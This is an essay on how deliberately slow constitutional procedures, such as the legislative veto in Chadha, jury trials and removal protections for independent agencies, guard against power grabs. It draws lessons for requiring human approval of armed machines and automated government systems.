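Jagdish Rai Chadha was born in Kenya, held a British passport and came to the United States as a student in 1966. His visa expired in 1972. Two years later an immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he was of good character and that leaving would cause him extreme hardship. The attorney general had to report every such suspension to Congress, and either the House or the Senate could then cancel it by passing a resolution, without the agreement of the other chamber or the president. Lawyers call this power a legislative veto.

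In December 1975, three days before the time limit ran out, the House cancelled six of 340 suspensions of deportation, including Chadha's. Members had no printed copy of the resolution and held no debate or recorded vote. They relied on a brief statement by Joshua Eilberg, who chaired the immigration subcommittee, that the six did not meet the hardship test. A year earlier, a colleague had asked Eilberg whether a similar resolution contradicted the attorney general, and Eilberg had wrongly said it did not. The House had 435 members, but few had the information they needed to refuse.

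Congress liked the legislative veto because the alternative was slow. It had once passed private bills for individual immigrants. With the veto, it could leave the decisions to officials and still reverse any it disliked. Congress first used the veto in 1932. By 1975 it had written 295 veto procedures into 196 laws, more than half of them since 1970.

The immigration service agreed with Chadha that this was unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that a resolution changing the legal rights of people outside Congress is lawmaking, whatever Congress calls it. A law must pass both chambers, and the president must have the chance to veto it. Where the Framers wanted one chamber to act alone, as with impeachment by the House, they wrote that into the Constitution. Burger accepted that the legislative veto might be useful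 but thought this irrelevant. The Framers had lived under rulers whose arbitrary acts went unchecked, and had knowingly chosen a process that often seems "clumsy, inefficient, even unworkable".

Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result on narrower grounds. The House had overruled a finding about one person, as an appeals court might, but without giving that person a lawyer or a hearing.

Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought modern government could hardly work without the legislative veto. Congress cannot write laws detailed enough to cover every case, he argued, so without the veto it must either leave serious problems unsolved or delegate its power to officials whom nobody elected. Presidents had accepted delegation subject to a veto for decades. Herbert Hoover proposed a version of it in 1929, when he wanted authority to reorganise the government. Presidents later submitted 115 reorganisation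 plans, of which Congress rejected 23.

Later events partly support White. Burger's ruling protected Chadha from a careless House, but it also weakened Congress's control over presidents. One law on White's list let the two chambers end a national emergency by a vote that the president could not block. Congress rewrote it in 1985 to comply with *Chadha*. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. With full attendance, a president now needs the support of only 34 senators to keep such a power.

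### Friction on purpose

In *Federalist* No. 51, a 1788 essay written to win support for the Constitution, James Madison called elections the main control on rulers but argued that a country also needed "auxiliary precautions". He thought each branch should have the legal means to resist the others, and its members should have personal motives for doing so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Madison did not expect officials to be good, but he expected a senator to defend the Senate because his own importance depended on it.

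In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld President Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster, Frank Myers, without the Senate consent that the law required. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that the Framers separated powers "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power". On his view, the Constitution used friction between the branches to protect people from autocracy, so a judge who removed that friction to help the president manage his staff would also remove the protection.

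Justice Robert Jackson addressed presidential power in emergencies in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Jackson, who voted with the majority against him, argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he defies its will. Truman's seizure fell into the weakest category because Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and declined.

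Jackson suspected that emergency powers tend to produce emergencies. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend basic rights without parliament's agreement, and governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years. He thought emergency powers had proved compatible with free government in Britain and France, where legislatures kept control of them. He admitted that lawmaking by deliberation was slow and inconvenient, but he knew of no other way to keep a government free for long.

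Truman gave the mills back the same day, and the steelworkers struck for 53 days in the middle of a war. That harm was easy to see. The decision's benefit was a precedent limiting future presidents, since few people believed Truman was about to become a dictator.

### Juries

Courts could decide cases faster without juries. Officials summon dozens of people, lawyers question them, and usually twelve give up days or weeks of work to hear evidence that a judge could have weighed alone. American juries must also be unanimous to convict anyone of a serious crime. Judges would mostly reach the same verdicts. In a survey from the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 criminal cases that juries had just tried, and the judges agreed with the juries about three times in four. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient.

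In 1769, when Parliament was letting officials decide more cases without juries, the jurist William Blackstone conceded that arbitrary powers, "well executed, are the most convenient". But he argued that a free people must accept delay and inconvenience to keep their liberty.

A New York trial of 1735 illustrates the benefit of deliberate inefficiency. The governor, William Cosby, had removed a chief justice who ruled against him and appointed another. He then had the printer John Peter Zenger tried for publishing attacks on him. Zenger's lawyer admitted that his client had printed them, which almost settled the matter under the law of the time. But the jurors, who unlike the new chief justice did not owe their positions to Cosby, acquitted Zenger anyway.

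Jurors have all the elements of a real veto. They hear the evidence from both sides, take as long as they need, and no one can overrule their acquittal. English judges have not been able to punish jurors for their verdicts since 1670, when a court freed Edward Bushell, a juror who had been jailed for helping to acquit two Quaker preachers. Jurors also return to their ordinary lives after the trial, so a ruler has no promotion to offer them.

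### When the cost is worth paying

A common argument in these texts is that a society should accept a slow procedure when it prevents a harm that is rare, grave and hard to reverse. Because the harm is rare, the procedure looks useless on most days. It matters that the harm is hard to reverse because voters and courts can correct an ordinary mistake later, but they can't correct a takeover by someone who controls them both.

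Suppose a procedure costs C a year to run and blocks or delays useful actions worth B. If it lowers the yearly chance of a power grab by d, and a successful one would do damage L, the procedure is worth keeping when

C + B < d × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C and B total $2 billion a year and that a power grab would cost $1 trillion a year for 20 years, making L $20 trillion. The procedure then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a power grab by at least one in 10,000.

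This low bar is also the argument's weakness. If L is large enough, the formula will justify almost any procedure, and nobody can measure a change of one in 10,000. Anyone using the formula needs separate evidence that the procedure stops something. Yoon's Cabinet meeting, for example, took five minutes and did not stop him from declaring martial law.

### From institutions to workers

Constitutions mostly divide authority among institutions rather than require many workers. With full attendance, a new law needs 218 representatives, 51 senators and the president. Those 270 people restrain one another because different voters chose them at different times, and no single person can dismiss them all. Ten thousand clerks under one minister lack that independence. The constitutional argument therefore supports giving a decision to people whom the leader cannot pick or remove, as threshold control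 does when the keyholders are independent. It gives little support to employing many people as such, so the jury is a better model for requiring human involvement than a civil service of two million employees.

The burden of a slow procedure also grows with the number of decisions. Congress passes a few hundred laws in a typical two-year term, so a slow procedure is manageable. Agencies make millions of decisions a year, and a rule that slows each one multiplies C by that number. By this reasoning, humans should approve rare, dangerous acts and changes to an automated system's rules, much as Robodebt and the Treasury's payments suggested.

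The Framers wanted lawmaking to be slow, but many of them wanted the execution of laws to be quick, and most requirements for human involvement would slow execution. This was the dispute in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

### Who can be dismissed

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By law a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, a protection the Supreme Court upheld in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not suit his priorities. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace leaders of independent agencies with loyalists. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled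 *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Framers rejected a committee-style executive because it was slow and because it hid who was to blame. He quoted a delegate, Charles Pinckney, who warned that an able council would thwart the president, and that with a weak council "he will shelter himself under their sanction". This is a serious objection to spreading approval among many officials, and it describes Yoon's use of his Cabinet quite well. If the president alone is responsible, Roberts wrote, voters know whom to thank and whom to dismiss. He also used *Chadha* against Slaughter, reasoning that the Court had struck down legislative vetoes despite their popularity, so the long history of independent agencies could not protect her job.

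Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, relied on the 1935 Court, which thought it obvious that someone who can be fired at will by another person will not stay independent of that person. Roberts answered that protecting an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress.

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with Roberts but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies power to write rules, prosecute and judge cases, perhaps only because it thought presidents would not control them. Now one person controls them all. Gorsuch suggested that a company out of favour might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, then face a new rule from the trade commission or a prosecution for a crime the securities regulator had just created. He called the delegation of these powers a ratchet, because Congress delegated them by simple majorities but would probably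 need enough votes to override a veto to take them back.

The Court made an exception the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, letting Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, stay in office while her lawsuit continues. The vote was 5–4, according to Texas Standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the majority upheld the governors' protection because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case.

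These decisions weaken one safeguard that looked promising for armed machines and AI, a panel of officials with fixed terms whom the president cannot dismiss. If the panel exercises executive power, Congress probably can't protect its members from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service adds that the reasoning might also apply to ordinary civil servants, a question the Court left open.

Congress can still set voting rules. Suppose a panel has five seats, no more than three for one party, and needs four votes to approve anything. A president who dismisses the two opposition members is left with three votes, and the panel cannot approve his plan until the Senate confirms somebody else. He can paralyse it, but he can't make it say yes. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum and supermajority rules among Congress's remaining options and warns that they could leave an agency slow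 or unable to act at all. For a trade regulator that would be a real loss. For a panel that authorises armed robots at home, it is mostly the purpose. (A president could still nominate a loyalist from the other party, so much depends on the Senate.)

### When slowness does harm

A default of no action favours whoever benefits from the status quo. Members of Congress introduced nearly 200 bills against lynching in the first half of the twentieth century. The House passed three, and southern senators blocked all three. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022. Any estimate of B has to include cases like this, where the people harmed by the delay were not those who valued the procedure.

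In *Presidents, Populism, and the Crisis of Democracy* (2020), William Howell and Terry Moe argue that the American system is so bad at solving problems that voters lose faith in it and turn to strongmen who promise to act alone. They would let presidents send bills to Congress for a prompt yes-or-no vote without amendments, while giving the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies more protection from presidents. If they are right, slow procedures can raise the chance of a power grab. In the formula above, d would then be negative, and no value of L could justify the procedure.

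Jackson used Weimar Germany as a warning about emergency powers, but it also fits Howell and Moe's account. The Reichstag was deadlocked by 1932 and passed only five laws that year, compared with 66 emergency decrees. Jackson would blame the decrees, while Howell and Moe would blame the deadlock, and both probably contributed. Hungary supports Jackson better because Orbán's government could pass laws quickly, and he used that speed to remove limits on his own power.

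Howell and Moe's point applies less to narrow requirements for human involvement. Few voters will turn to a strongman because five officials had to agree before armed robots could enter the capital. Voters do notice when the government cannot fix health care or pay pensions on time, so a rule that made people wait months for benefits could do the damage Howell and Moe describe.

### Going around the procedure

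Officials also evade burdensome procedures without repealing them. Louis Fisher, who studied Congress for the Congressional Research Service, counted more than 400 new legislative vetoes enacted in the two decades or so after *Chadha*. Most require an agency to get approval from the committees that control its budget before it moves money. In 1984 Ronald Reagan announced that his administration would ignore such provisions. A House committee responded by threatening to remove NASA's permission to exceed certain spending limits. NASA's head, James Beggs, wrote to the committees proposing an informal deal under which the agency would still ask them first. The agency wanted flexibility and the committees wanted control, so neither had a reason to go to court.

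Plea bargaining has similarly reduced the role of juries. In the federal courts in 2022, about 90 per cent of defendants pleaded guilty and about 2 per cent went to trial. Prosecutors get guilty pleas by making trials risky. In the 1970s a Kentucky prosecutor offered Paul Hayes five years if he pleaded guilty to forging a cheque for $88.30, and threatened him with a charge carrying a mandatory life sentence, because of his earlier convictions, if he refused. Hayes chose a trial and got life. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence 5–4 in 1978.

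An innocent person can rationally give way to such a threat. Suppose the plea offer is two years, and a trial carries a 15 per cent chance of a 20-year sentence. The expected sentence at trial is then three years, so many people will plead guilty. The jury still exists, but the state threatens defendants with a much longer sentence for using it. A government could weaken a requirement for human involvement in the same way, for example by processing an application in a day if the applicant waives human review and in a year if she doesn't.

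Juries still have some value against a power grab despite plea bargaining, because a defendant can insist on a jury trial. A politician whom the government charges on false evidence has more reason than most defendants to risk a trial, and the government would most want to avoid a public trial.

### What kept some of them going

The procedures that lasted had somebody who gained from defending them, as Madison predicted. Presidents of both parties benefit from the power to veto bills, which helps explain why the executive branch took Chadha's side against Congress. Defendants benefit from juries, and budget committees benefit from legislative vetoes, which survive even though the Court has declared them unconstitutional. The independent commissioners had a weaker defender, because although Congress had created their protection from removal, Slaughter had to go to court herself against a president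 who could fill her seat.

A rule requiring human involvement also needs people with a reason to defend it. Opposing parties will fight for their right to watch a vote count because each fears the other. But no particular group gains from a rule that a person must read surveillance reports, so whoever writes that rule would have to create defenders, perhaps by giving the people named in the reports a right to sue.

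Court enforcement also matters, and the best example is Truman's return of the steel mills. But judges can also end a protection, as they did with the one for trade commissioners after 91 years. Rules written into the Constitution, such as passage by both chambers and trial by jury, have proved safer than rules that depend on a statute and a precedent.

Finally, it helps if nothing happens when people fail to approve. A bill that one chamber ignores does not become law, and a divided jury convicts nobody. Delegated power often reverses this default. Trump's emergency, for example, continued after both chambers had voted to end it. Congress can restore the default without a legislative veto, because Burger noted in *Chadha* that it may limit how long an authority lasts. Suppose a law let a president use armed machines against crowds for three days, and no longer unless Congress passed an extension.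 He would need a majority in both chambers to get a fourth day, and the 34 loyal senators who could sustain a veto would not be enough.
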